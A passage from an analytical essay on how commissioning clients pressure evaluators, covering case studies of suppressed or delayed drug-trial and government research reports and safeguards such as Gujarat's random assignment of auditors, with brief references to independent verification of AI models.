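The statistics don't prove that officials rigged the questions. A ministry may write tight questions for programmes it understands well and has reason to like, and give researchers more freedom where it is puzzled or worried. Jointly written questions also produced at least as many favourable reports as questions the government wrote alone, which is odd if dictation is the problem. Still, the pattern exposes a weakness in a common rule, which *Policy research under pressure* recommends for the Dutch ministry. The rule would give officials a say over the topic and the question, but not over the method or the conclusions. This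 would help the ministry avoid paying for an answer it has no use for, but it would also let officials influence the question, and that kind of influence had the strongest link with favourable reports in Britain.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the question. One British academic described an experiment in which officials would not let the team compare the government's scheme with a realistic control group, and said the answer was not worth having. A tight budget can also prevent a useful answer, even when officials forbid nothing. The LSE group cites research by Salisbury and colleagues on health service evaluations in which budgets, deadlines and prescribed methods prevented clear judgements about whether a policy worked. The commissioners instead asked for service providers' comments and general measures of satisfaction, which tend to be more flattering. Among the academics,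 47% thought that keeping costs down played too large a part in what the government commissioned, and 23% disagreed.

Officials can also influence who and what gets counted. Another academic reported that civil servants had replaced the whole sample of case studies, making it more likely to include people who supported the policy. In the Netherlands, a committee member recalled a request to use the previous year's figures because the year under study looked bad. Only one of 27 American clients said they had withheld important information, while 21 of 26 said they had often supplied information early. But withholding information is probably the form of influence that evaluators are least likely to detect and clients are least likely to admit.

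Day-to-day supervision seems to matter less. About 73% of the British academics thought they had the right amount of contact with officials during the project, and 17% thought they had too much. Those who thought they had too much were no more likely to write a favourable report.

### The draft and the summary

Most complaints in the British survey were about drafts. The questionnaire asked about requests for "substantial" changes, meaning changes to the interpretation of findings or the weight given to them. A third of the academics had received one or two such requests for their latest report, and another 19% had received more.

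In one case an official insisted, against the researchers' advice, on a set of figures that he expected to make the programme look good. When the figures did not, he wanted them taken out of both the report and its executive summary. The lead researcher refused, and the department's project team emailed and telephoned four or five times a day until the figures were removed from the summary. They presumably stayed in the full report, where people who read only the summary would not see them. A Dutch researcher similarly agreed to move findings into a footnote, despite preferring to have them in the main text.

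A client can claim more in its own publicity than the report found, even if it leaves the report unchanged. The Dutch ministry issued a press release saying that its focused approach to serious crimes had reduced reoffending. The WODC study it cited had found a fall in these crimes, but no correlation or causal link with the new policy.

Officials can usually put pressure on researchers without giving an order. The WODC's agreement with the ministry banned direct orders to interfere with research, so officials might instead suggest that a researcher review a conclusion for "methodological reasons", or a senior director might invite a junior researcher for a talk. Some officials applied pressure through their seats on the committees that were supposed to protect the studies. One official marked the changes he wanted to a conclusion in the text, and the committee rejected them after several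 unpleasant discussions.

People on the client's side want different things. British academics often described the government's research managers as allies who defended them against policy officials. The academics also complained about steering groups that included the people who ran the programme. One academic found it hard to discuss a critical draft openly in front of people whose livelihoods depended on the programme.

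### How often evaluators gave way

The American evaluators thought 16% of the episodes had ended in actual misrepresentation. They were least content with the outcome when someone had changed the report without their consent. In Britain, the LSE group asked 89 academics how they had responded to requests for changes. Only 5% had refused them all, 20% had made the changes as requested and 74% had compromised. Many said they had given in only on cosmetic points, but each decided for themselves which points were cosmetic.

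The LSE group took this as a sign of successful resistance, because researchers who compromised were not significantly more likely to produce a favourable report (52%) than researchers who had received no requests for changes (46%). This inference seems weak, because a ministry has most reason to ask for changes when a draft is critical. If the researchers then soften a very critical draft, the report may still be mildly critical, and the survey would miss the change. If they soften it a lot, the report becomes favourable, and the group that compromised ends up with about the same share of favourable reports as the others. Of the 13 academics who made every change, only two produced a favourable report, perhaps because they had started with the harshest drafts. Measuring how much the requests changed the reports would require comparing the drafts with the published versions.

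The Dutch answers are even harder to interpret. Only 3% of the WODC's researchers said they had changed results for policy reasons, but 9% of outside researchers and 10% of committee members said they had seen WODC researchers do it. *Policy research under pressure* suggests, plausibly, that the researchers may have been protecting their image, but several people on a committee can witness the same altered report, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The survey defined unwanted influence as pressure strong enough that a researcher decides to change the design or outcome against his or her conviction. By that definition, the 29% of WODC researchers who said they had experienced it had all given way. Yet 61% of the unit's researchers said that officials' attempts had failed because they refused to make any changes, so many respondents evidently used a looser definition.

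Evaluators may also soften a report before anyone asks them to. The LSE group calls this docility, and tested for it by checking whether officials gave more freedom to researchers who had done a lot of government work. Among the most experienced researchers, 84% did not report too much contact with officials, compared with 71% of those on their first contract. The difference was not statistically significant, and even a significant one would be weak evidence of docility, since experienced researchers need less supervision. Surveys are a poor way to detect this kind of influence because, if Moore and colleagues are right that pressure usually biases people without their noticing, the evaluators it affects most will sincerely report that they changed nothing.

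Another reason to doubt that the British results apply widely is that the LSE group surveyed only academics, who have university careers to protect and can do without the next contract more easily than a consultancy can. The group left out researchers at commercial firms partly because they had not answered its early approaches. It also rated 215 published evaluations and found that 52% of those by academics were positive, compared with 58% of those by private consultants and 62% of those by the government's own researchers. These differences were not statistically significant.

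### What clients say

Most clients don't think they pressure evaluators. None of the 32 American clients who answered the question could recall an evaluator accusing them of it, and only one of 39 Swiss clients could. However, *The big bad wolf's view* (Pleger and Hadorn, 2018) points out that about half of evaluators in earlier studies had felt pressured. Evaluators who hope for more work have a good reason not to complain. The clients who press hardest may also not answer questionnaires about it.

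The American clients admitted to more when the questions were more specific. Of the 27 who answered, 17 had asked an evaluator to rephrase evaluative sentences, eight to leave parts out, and seven to make the presentation more positive. Of the 18 who described how they reacted to an evaluation that dissatisfied them, four had told the evaluator that they would not consider him or her for future work, and one had threatened not to publish the report.

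Schmidli and colleagues found that clients who had been dissatisfied with an evaluation were more likely to have used destructive influence. The clients usually blamed poor quality, and some were no doubt right. But one complained that the report did not emphasise the project's strengths enough, possibly because the project had few. The survey received only 62 usable replies from more than 56,000 invitations, so it is evidence that some clients behave this way but not of how common the behaviour is. It also counts some harmless behaviour as destructive, such as renegotiating the fee and telling evaluators how others would have done the work. Schmidli and colleagues acknowledge that a request for a more positive presentation may correct a factual error.

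### Correction and distortion

A count of requested changes is therefore of little use until someone separates the proper requests from the improper ones. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019), an article in the *American Journal of Evaluation*, criticises evaluators who treat any request as an attack on their independence. It argues that nobody should ask evaluators to misrepresent findings, but that evaluators make mistakes and should accept criticism. An evaluator who refuses every change will publish errors that the client could have caught.

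Pleger and Sager (2018), in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*, classify influence by whether it is explicit and whether it makes the evaluation better or worse. Applied to the wells, their four types look like this:

| | Makes the evaluation better | Makes the evaluation worse |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | *Betterment*: the charity points out that the firm visited the wrong village | *Distortion*: the charity asks the firm to cut the section on broken pumps |
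| Implicit | *Support*: the charity sends its drilling records before the firm asks | *Undermining*: the charity keeps proposing amendments until the work falls behind |

Schmidli and colleagues set out three questions for telling good influence from bad. Is the party aware that it is exerting influence? Will the consequences lower the quality of the evaluation? Will they violate scientific standards? The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence. The last question counts most.

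The question about awareness doesn't help much. A charity that corrects the name of a village knows what it is doing, so even a proper request gets a yes to this question. A client can also ask for a distortion in good faith. The American evaluators believed that the stakeholder knew the request was for misrepresentation in only about 40% of episodes. A programme manager who has worked on the wells for five years may sincerely think that a fair report would be kinder.

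Testing for motive has the same weakness. *Policy research under pressure* treats influence as undue when officials aim to distort an evaluation for policy reasons, and does not count correcting small factual errors. But officials can present a political objection as a methodological one, as the article notes. An objection made for selfish reasons can also be correct. If the charity complains about a miscount because it is embarrassing, the firm should still correct the number.

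It seems better to judge a requested change by its effect on a reader who knows only the report. The change is a correction if it brings that reader's beliefs closer to the evidence and a distortion if it moves them further away. The client's motive may be a good reason to check the request carefully, but it doesn't settle whether to accept it.

### A true edit that makes the finding milder

Suppose the firm's draft says that six of 30 pumps were broken and gave no water. The charity replies that it has ordered parts for all six and booked a mechanic, and asks the firm to describe them as "awaiting maintenance" instead. The firm checks and confirms that the charity has ordered the parts and booked the mechanic.

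Judged by Pleger and Sager's questions, the charity knows what it is asking for, and the change would lower the report's quality. The change would also violate a scientific standard that forbids misleading readers, though not one that forbids only false statements, since every word of the new sentence is accurate. Someone who reads that a pump is awaiting maintenance may picture a routine service and never learn that the village has no water, so replacing the sentence is a distortion.

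The firm could keep its sentence and add that the charity has ordered the parts. This still makes the finding milder, but the change is justified because a reader deciding whether to fund the charity ought to know that repairs are on the way. If the pumps had been dry for a year and the charity ordered the parts a week after it saw the draft, the firm should say that too, or the addition will mislead readers.

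Other requests are harder to judge. The charity might prefer "24 of 30 pumps worked" to "six of 30 were broken". Both statements give the same information, and the firm could reasonably use either or both. It can ask whether it would accept an equally accurate change that made the charity look worse. If it wouldn't, it is probably responding to the client rather than the evidence.

Even a firm that accepts only true corrections can end up with a slanted report, because the charity chooses which errors to mention. If a draft has ten small mistakes, five that make the charity look worse than it is and five that make it look better, the charity may point out only the first five. Once the firm has checked and corrected those, the report has half as many mistakes, but all of them are in the charity's favor. The same thing can happen in any accuracy review in which only the evaluated party comments,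 including AI companies' reviews of outside assessments of their models. The firm has to look for the favorable mistakes itself, or show the draft to someone with a reason to find them, such as the villagers whose pumps are dry.

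## Control over when and whether a report is published

A charity that can't change a report's wording may still have power over its release. The table ranks seven such powers from weakest to strongest. The stronger the power, the less the evaluator can still do if the other side uses it fully. The examples again involve the wells and are set while a foundation is deciding whether to renew the charity's grant.

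| Power | What the charity may do | How a critical finding can lose its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn the publication date in advance | The charity puts out its own favourable account first |
| Comment period | Send its views before publication | The firm spends weeks answering them |
| Accuracy review | Point out factual errors, which the firm may or may not accept | A long list of alleged errors makes sound work look doubtful |
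| Redaction | Remove certain passages | The number of dry wells disappears |
| Delay | Postpone publication | The foundation renews the grant first |
| Approval right | Refuse consent | Nobody outside sees the report |
| Ownership of the data | Keep the inspection records and decide who uses them | The firm can't write the report, or the charity publishes the figures with its own conclusions |

How much control a right gives the charity over publication depends on the details of the contract. A comment period with no deadline lets the charity delay publication, and a right to redact whatever it considers confidential is close to a right to approve the report. Redaction can also do more harm than delay, because a delayed report eventually appears in full.

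Suppose the firm finishes its report on 1 March and the foundation decides on 1 June. That leaves 92 days, so a 30-day review does no harm. If the charity can hold the report for 100 days, the foundation will decide without it, and the effect on that decision is the same as if the charity had suppressed the report. The foundation can still read the report before the next grant, but if grants last three years, the count will be out of date by then. The charity usually knows when the foundation will decide, so it can work out how long a delay it needs.

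### Betty Dong and Boots

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about comparing it with three other preparations of the same hormone. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, and both Flint and Dong expected the study to show that it was better. Under the contract Dong signed in May 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, describes what happened next.

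The university's rules gave a sponsor 30 days to comment, and another 60 if it wanted to file a patent, but did not let it veto publication. Until 1993, however, the university had no general requirement for a central office to check such contracts, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

After Boots Pharmaceuticals took over Flint, Dong sent Boots the results at the end of 1990. They showed that all four preparations were equivalent. Boots spent the next four years alleging faults in the study, but two university investigations found only minor problems that were easy to correct. JAMA sent the paper to five reviewers, accepted it and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days earlier because a university lawyer had told her that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. An earlier university lawyer had been reassuring because such clauses had never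 stopped a paper before. But by 1995 Boots's drug business was up for sale and the possible damages had grown.

The chemical company BASF bought that business in March 1995 for $1.4 billion. Rennie suggests that the delay may have protected the price. He can't prove it, but the finding was published too late to affect the sale. It also reached patients and insurers late. Dong and her colleagues had estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other preparations might save $356 million a year. At that rate, the 27-month delay in publication, to April 1997, cost up to about $800 million. The true figure must be lower, because many doctors would have kept prescribing Synthroid.

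In July 1995, Boots employees published a 16-page reanalysis of the UCSF results, which concluded that the preparations were not therapeutically equivalent. The reanalysis did not acknowledge the people who had done the study, and its lead author was an associate editor of the journal that printed it. An approval right alone would have let Boots keep the results secret, but because it also held the data, it could publish the opposite conclusion while the researchers' own paper remained blocked.

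The American Thyroid Association debated asking the company, by then part of BASF's subsidiary Knoll, to release the paper, and narrowly voted not to. The association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll. Its members also couldn't judge the paper because it was unpublished, and the paper's senior author stayed away from the debate partly because the contract barred him from discussing it.

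Knoll stopped opposing publication in November 1996. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story that April, and the US Food and Drug Administration had just found that the company had illegally misbranded Synthroid, noting that it had not disclosed Dong's results. JAMA then published the paper unchanged.

Knoll's president had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk. Rennie, a deputy editor of the journal that had accepted the paper, is not a neutral judge of that claim. He concedes that, although average levels of one important hormone were similar on all four preparations, individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone switching drugs. That was a reasonable objection, but Boots didn't need a veto to make it, since JAMA printed Knoll's criticisms alongside the paper.

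### Remune and the missing data

The Immune Response Corporation had no clear right to approve papers about its HIV treatment Remune, but it held the data. According to UCSF (2000), the Remune trial involved 2,527 patients at 77 medical centres. It ended early, in May 1999, after an independent monitoring board found no clinical benefit. In its press release about the trial's end, the company still claimed that Remune had reduced the amount of virus in a subset of patients.

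In January 2000 the company offered the complete data to the lead researchers, James Kahn of UCSF and three colleagues, but set conditions. *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access* (Morton 2000) quotes the memo in which the company required its written approval of "the content, analysis, results and discussion" of any paper, its prior approval of any further analysis, and a one-year limit on access. The researchers refused and wrote their paper from the data that the monitoring board had already seen, which they estimated to include 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression.

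Their contract did require them to show the company the manuscript so it could check for proprietary information. UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000) gives the dates. The company received the draft on 4 July and commented on 8 August, and the researchers returned a version with some of its changes on 23 August. On 1 September the company began arbitration to block publication and demanded $7 million to $10 million in damages. JAMA published the paper on 1 November. The company's shares fell 24% that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Immune Response Shares Fall 24%*.

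The company told CBS News that Kahn had broken a confidentiality agreement and left out favourable results. The dispute was mainly about 250 patients who had given blood more often than the rest. The company saw an effect at certain weeks, while the researchers, using the method in the trial's written protocol, found no significant difference. The researchers had the better argument, because anyone who chooses time points after seeing the results can usually find some favourable ones. But Alexandra Levine, of the University of Southern California, asked Morton why readers should not see the company's analysis as well. The paper could easily have included it, labelled as unplanned.

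The university and the company disagreed about what their contracts allowed. The university's lawyer said three documents gave the researchers the right to publish, while the company said the agreement gave the researchers access only to data from UCSF's own patients. The company withdrew its demand for damages in September 2001, as BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001) reported.

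The researchers could publish only because the monitoring board had needed most of the data while the trial was still running. Their paper lacked data from the patients' final visits, which could have revealed more about side effects. The company also refused to give them the addresses of the investigators at the 77 sites, so they couldn't circulate their draft. The paper appeared 18 months after the trial ended, and Kahn said some patients could have used that time to join trials of other drugs.

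### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Rennie recounts that in 1995 the physician Nancy Olivieri published an optimistic article about deferiprone, a drug from the Canadian company Apotex that removes excess iron from people with the blood disease thalassaemia. As her trials went on, she found that iron was building up in the livers of patients who had taken the drug as directed for two years. She also had doubts about the drug's safety. She broke a confidentiality agreement by presenting her results at a scientific meeting. Apotex disagreed with her interpretation and tried unsuccessfully to block the presentation. When Rennie later asked to speak to her, she declined on her lawyer's advice because she thought the company might sue.

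Even if Apotex sincerely believed that she had misread the data, doctors would have needed to see both interpretations, and a confidentiality agreement lets the company withhold hers.

The findings came out in all three disputes, which is partly why people know about them. Sheldon Krimsky, a science policy analyst, told Morton that investigators more typically compromise to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of future funding. Such compromises are much less likely to be reported in a newspaper.

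### How common these clauses are

Contracts give a better idea of how common these powers are, but researchers seldom get to see them. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that Peter Gøtzsche and his colleagues worked in Denmark because they could not get access to trial protocols in Britain. They examined 44 protocols for industry-initiated drug trials from 1994 and 1995. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006), the Danish version of the study, reports that the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 22 of them, and that another 18 contained other constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published papers mentioned the sponsor's ownership or approval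 rights.

Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) notes that the sample included only trials that had led to a publication. The sample therefore left out any trial whose sponsor had blocked every paper, so it can show how often sponsors held these powers but not how often they used them.

A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), covered trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. It found 647 protocols with some industry involvement, of which 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of those (86%), the company could disapprove a paper or at least review it. Kasenda and colleagues first tried to count vetoes and reviews separately, but the wording was often so ambiguous that they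 combined them, so the 86% is not the share of trials with a veto. The ambiguity may give the company leverage, because a researcher who can't tell whether a clause allows a veto has to consider the cost of finding out in court.

Of 268 published trials with a publication agreement that the team could read, 197 (74%) had papers that didn't mention it. Another 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction.

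The power to block papers does not necessarily reduce the number published. In the same sample, 60% of company-sponsored trials led to a full journal article, as did 60% of trials that academic investigators sponsored with some help from industry. Either companies seldom used their vetoes to stop a paper altogether, or trials of both kinds went unpublished for different reasons. The comparison does not measure what the companies changed or how long they took. The evidence is also old, since half of the articles appeared before 2008, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry-academia publication agreements include limits on publication of trial results* (2016).

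Rennie cites two American surveys from the 1990s of other kinds of research. In a study of research centres that universities ran with industry, 35% of agreements let the sponsor delete information, 53% let it delay publication and 30% allowed both, so 58% allowed at least one. In a survey of 2,100 life scientists, almost a fifth had delayed results for more than six months. Of these 410, 28% said one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. That is about 5% of everyone surveyed, and some may have been protecting their own theories rather than a sponsor.

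### Government research that arrives late

The British government spends about £2.5 billion a year on research to guide policy. After several reports that departments had held back awkward findings, the campaign group Sense about Science asked Stephen Sedley, a former appeal court judge, to investigate. In *Missing Evidence*, Sedley (2016) found no recent evidence of indefinite suppression but good evidence of delay. He argued that delay can be just as damaging, because it keeps the evidence from Parliament and the press while they could still use it.

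One of Sedley's cases was a pilot scheme that the government announced in 2012 to let patients register with a family doctor outside their own area. Only 43 of 345 eligible practices took part, and 15 of those registered no outside patients. The final evaluation appeared in March 2014, in the same week as a new contract that gave patients this choice. The health department had received an incomplete interim report during the contract negotiations, but the public had seen nothing. Sedley thought the negotiations might well have gone differently if the results had been available. He couldn't establish whether peer review, revisions, ministerial pressure or inertia had delayed the report, but the effect on the negotiations would have been the same whatever the cause.

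The evidence of political motives is stronger for a study of food banks. A steering committee approved the study in June 2013. The next month, a minister argued that more people were using food banks because there were more food banks, and rejected any link with the government's benefit reforms. The study identified an immediate financial crisis, often related to changes in benefits, as an important cause of food bank use. It was not published until February 2014. The environment department blamed the delay on quality checks, while the authors said that the first peer review had been positive and that worries about policy came later. Under their contract, the department apparently owned the results and could prevent publication without giving a reason.

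Researchers sometimes agree in advance to a publication date that suits the government. A team in Sheffield estimated that a minimum price for alcohol would prevent about 625 deaths a year after ten years, compared with about 15 for a ban on selling it below cost. The government released the study on the day it rejected the minimum price and chose the ban. The researchers said that nobody had barred them from publishing and that they had agreed from the outset to wait for the government's response to its consultation. Although everyone kept to the agreement, the public had no chance to discuss the figures before the decision.

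A small part of a report can delay all of it. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told Sedley about a 200-page study of mental health that was delayed because two pages on recession and depression clashed with a speech on the economy. Departments can also publish a report where few people will look. One academic told the LSE GV314 Group that a department had "buried" a report among historical research on its website after a change of government.

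Most of the trouble may be disorganisation, which is how Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government reads Sedley's findings in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*. Only four of the 24 departments Sedley asked could give him a full list of the research they had carried out or commissioned, and ten said that finding the information would cost too much. But poor records also help an official who wants to withhold a report, because nobody outside the department can tell that it is missing.

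Some people defend delay. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, told Sedley that releasing criticism before the government has a response could damage public confidence when safety is at stake. That can justify a short wait, which she said departments should explain. The economist Jonathan Portes raised a more difficult objection, that ministers will commission much less research if they know they must publish all of it on a fixed timetable. Sedley replied that departments with public research registers are among the most active in research. This is weak evidence, since a department that commissions many studies has more need of a register.

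### Charities that must agree to a review

Charity evaluators such as GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators research charities and recommend some of them to donors. The charities usually don't commission these reviews, but they hold the budgets and internal results that a reviewer needs. In return for cooperation, an evaluator could let the charity check the review for accuracy but remain free to publish its own conclusions, or it could promise not to publish without the charity's consent.

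A promise to publish reviews only with the charity's consent distorts what donors see, even if every published review is honest. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten charities and finds five strong and five weak. All the strong ones agree to publication, but only one of the weak ones does. Donors then see six reviews, five of them favourable (83%), although only half of the charities reviewed are strong.

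Naming the charities that refused would help, but donors could draw the wrong conclusion. A charity might refuse because the review would identify staff in a country where their work is dangerous, or because it has nobody free to check a long draft. The timing of consent matters more, because a charity that has to give permanent consent before the review begins cannot withdraw it after reading the conclusions. Some weak charities will then decline to take part, but they will have to guess what the review would conclude, and some will guess wrong.

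An evaluator that never asks for consent avoids this bias but may lose access. If five of the ten charities stop cooperating, donors will have five complete reviews and five that rely on public documents. Donors may still be better off this way, provided the evaluator says which reviews are which.

### Good reasons to see a report first

Reviewing a report before publication can protect people and secrets as well as catch errors. A report may identify villagers who complained in confidence. In other fields, it may describe a weakness that a criminal could exploit or a manufacturing process that a competitor could copy. The University of California's extra 60 days gave sponsors time to apply for a patent before a paper disclosed the invention.

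These reasons justify limited powers, but none of them requires an approval right over the whole report. An accuracy review is enough to correct mistakes. Privacy and trade secrets may require redaction, and a security flaw or a patent may require a short delay. The difficult exception is a finding that cannot be separated from a trade secret. If the charity's pumps use a secret sealant that poisons the water, the firm may not be able to warn the villagers properly without saying what is in it. Safety should come first, but a contract that protects all trade secrets without exception would prohibit the disclosure.

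### Remedies aimed at release

A contract can set a fixed review window, such as 30 days for the charity to respond, and let the firm publish on day 31 whether or not the charity has replied. Sedley considered a month's notice acceptable if the contract specifies it in advance and the government does not meanwhile ask people to trust a policy based on results they cannot see. The window has to be in the contract itself. UCSF had a 30-day rule throughout Dong's dispute, but she had signed a contract that contradicted it, and the university decided that the contract took precedence. The contract should also say that a revised draft doesn't restart the 30 days. Even then, a company can respond on time and threaten to sue, as Immune Response did. UCSF could afford to fight that claim, but a small evaluator might have to give in.

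*Closed lists of grounds for redaction.* In 2014 the environment department released a study of the rural effects of drilling for shale gas with large sections missing. MPs and campaigners said that the department had removed evidence that house prices would fall. The department argued that early disclosure could close down officials' discussion of possible effects, a reason that could cover almost any unwelcome finding. A closed list would limit redactions to stated grounds, such as personal data or a specific security risk, and the report could mark each gap with its ground. But someone still has to decide whether a passage fits a ground, and readers can't check that decision without seeing the passage. In the shale gas case the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, ordered full publication, but not until June 2015. A private contract would need to name its own referee and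 set a deadline for the ruling.

In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit leading journals, set a rule against publishing trials in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. According to Kasenda and colleagues, the committee advises researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the full data or their freedom to analyse, interpret and submit the results. The rule helps researchers negotiate, because a sponsor that insists on a veto may lose the chance to publish in a prestigious journal. But it has no effect on papers that sponsors never allow anyone to submit. It also relies on authors to describe their contracts accurately, which many in Kasenda and colleagues' sample did not do. Gøtzsche and colleagues found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004, three years after the rule, although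 they couldn't tell how many sponsors had since stopped enforcing them.

A public register records, before a study's results are known, that the study exists, what it will measure and when it should end. Outsiders can then notice if no report appears, or if the researchers report a different measure from the one they planned. Medical journals later made registration a condition of publishing a trial. Registering the method of analysis too would help readers judge disputes like the one over Remune's 250 patients. But a register can't make anyone publish, and it is of limited use without the date a report is due. The environment department's research database, one of the better ones that Sedley found, had start and finish dates but no field for intended publication.

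Sedley's first recommendation was a single public register of all the research that the government commissions from outsiders. A year later, Lord Young told the House of Lords on the government's behalf that departments could already publish their research on the GOV.UK website (Hansard, 2017). Sedley's witnesses had not found that website much help. One civil servant told him that they would never think to look for research there and would ask somebody they knew.

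## Safeguards that protect evaluators

A contract that lets the firm publish on day 31 is little help if the firm expects to lose its next contract for doing so. Some safeguards remove the charity's leverage. If a water regulator chooses and pays the firm, for example, the charity has no fee to withhold. Other safeguards limit how the charity can use its leverage, so that it still pays the firm but can't cancel the contract because it dislikes the count. A third kind reveals the leverage or its effects to outsiders, for instance by publishing the contract or having a second firm recount some of the wells.

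The three kinds of safeguard target different premises of the argument about funding. Removing leverage targets the first premise, that the evaluator needs something from an interested party, or the third, that this party can identify lenient evaluators and reward them. Restraining leverage targets only the third, because the charity still holds something the firm needs. Revealing leverage targets the fourth, that reputation, law and conscience are too weak, because reputation and law work better when outsiders can see what happened. None of these safeguards affects the second premise, because the charity will still want a high count.

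### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

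In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them the third-party audits were unreliable. Auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

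The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
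- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeats earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

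| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

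The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The clearest fall was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly because the board reserved those for plants far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which may be due to chance. A few extreme readings at old-system plants account for part of the overall difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. J-PAL, the research network to which the team belongs, claims a 28% cut in air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce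 pollution*, but the fall in air pollution alone was not statistically significant.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each separately. Two findings hint that accuracy pay and rechecks mattered. Reported pollution at new-system plants jumped just as accuracy pay began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a recent recheck, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too. Extra income is unlikely to explain the improvement, since firms that worked under both systems received it and still under-reported pollution at the plants that hired them.

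Duflo and colleagues think random assignment, higher fees and rechecks depend on each other. Without rechecks, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe and invent the readings. With rechecks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors known for leniency would still get work. Random assignment at the old prices would leave auditors too little money to take any readings. This argument is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result.

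Increasing inspections alone had less effect. In a separate part of the project, retired staff of the pollution board raised the number of government inspections from about two to four a year per plant. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports preliminary results showing more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

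Two things limit how far the Gujarat result extends to other evaluators. First, auditors there often made up readings, knowing they were false, so the experiment provides less evidence about the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues describe. Second, a college could repeat a pollution reading within days, but the evaluation of a five-year programme is much harder to repeat.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a statewide rule in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price. 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, counts this as a case of research changing policy. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. They bar auditors from projects where they have family, financial or past consulting ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental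 compliance & governance*. Policy Circle argues in *Environment Audit Rules 2025* that the country also needs pooled fees, so that the audited company doesn't pay its auditor directly.

### Levies, core funding and rotation

A levy can finance a pooled fund by charging every organisation of a certain kind, regardless of its evaluation results. No single payer can then stop the money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) collects existing arrangements as models for AI. Few of these arrangements completely remove leverage over evaluators.

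| Arrangement | Who pays | Leverage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, which oversees US auditors | Listed companies and brokers, by a compulsory fee | Companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves |
| US government reviews of new drugs | Drug companies, by fees since 1992 | The industry has a voice whenever Congress renews the fees |
| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | In some cases the firm also appoints the reviewer |
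| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Brands that sign up, on a sliding scale | Brands can decide not to sign |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US environmental agency and vehicle makers | Either side can reduce its share |
| Oversight Board for Meta's content decisions | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The trust needs more money from Meta to continue |

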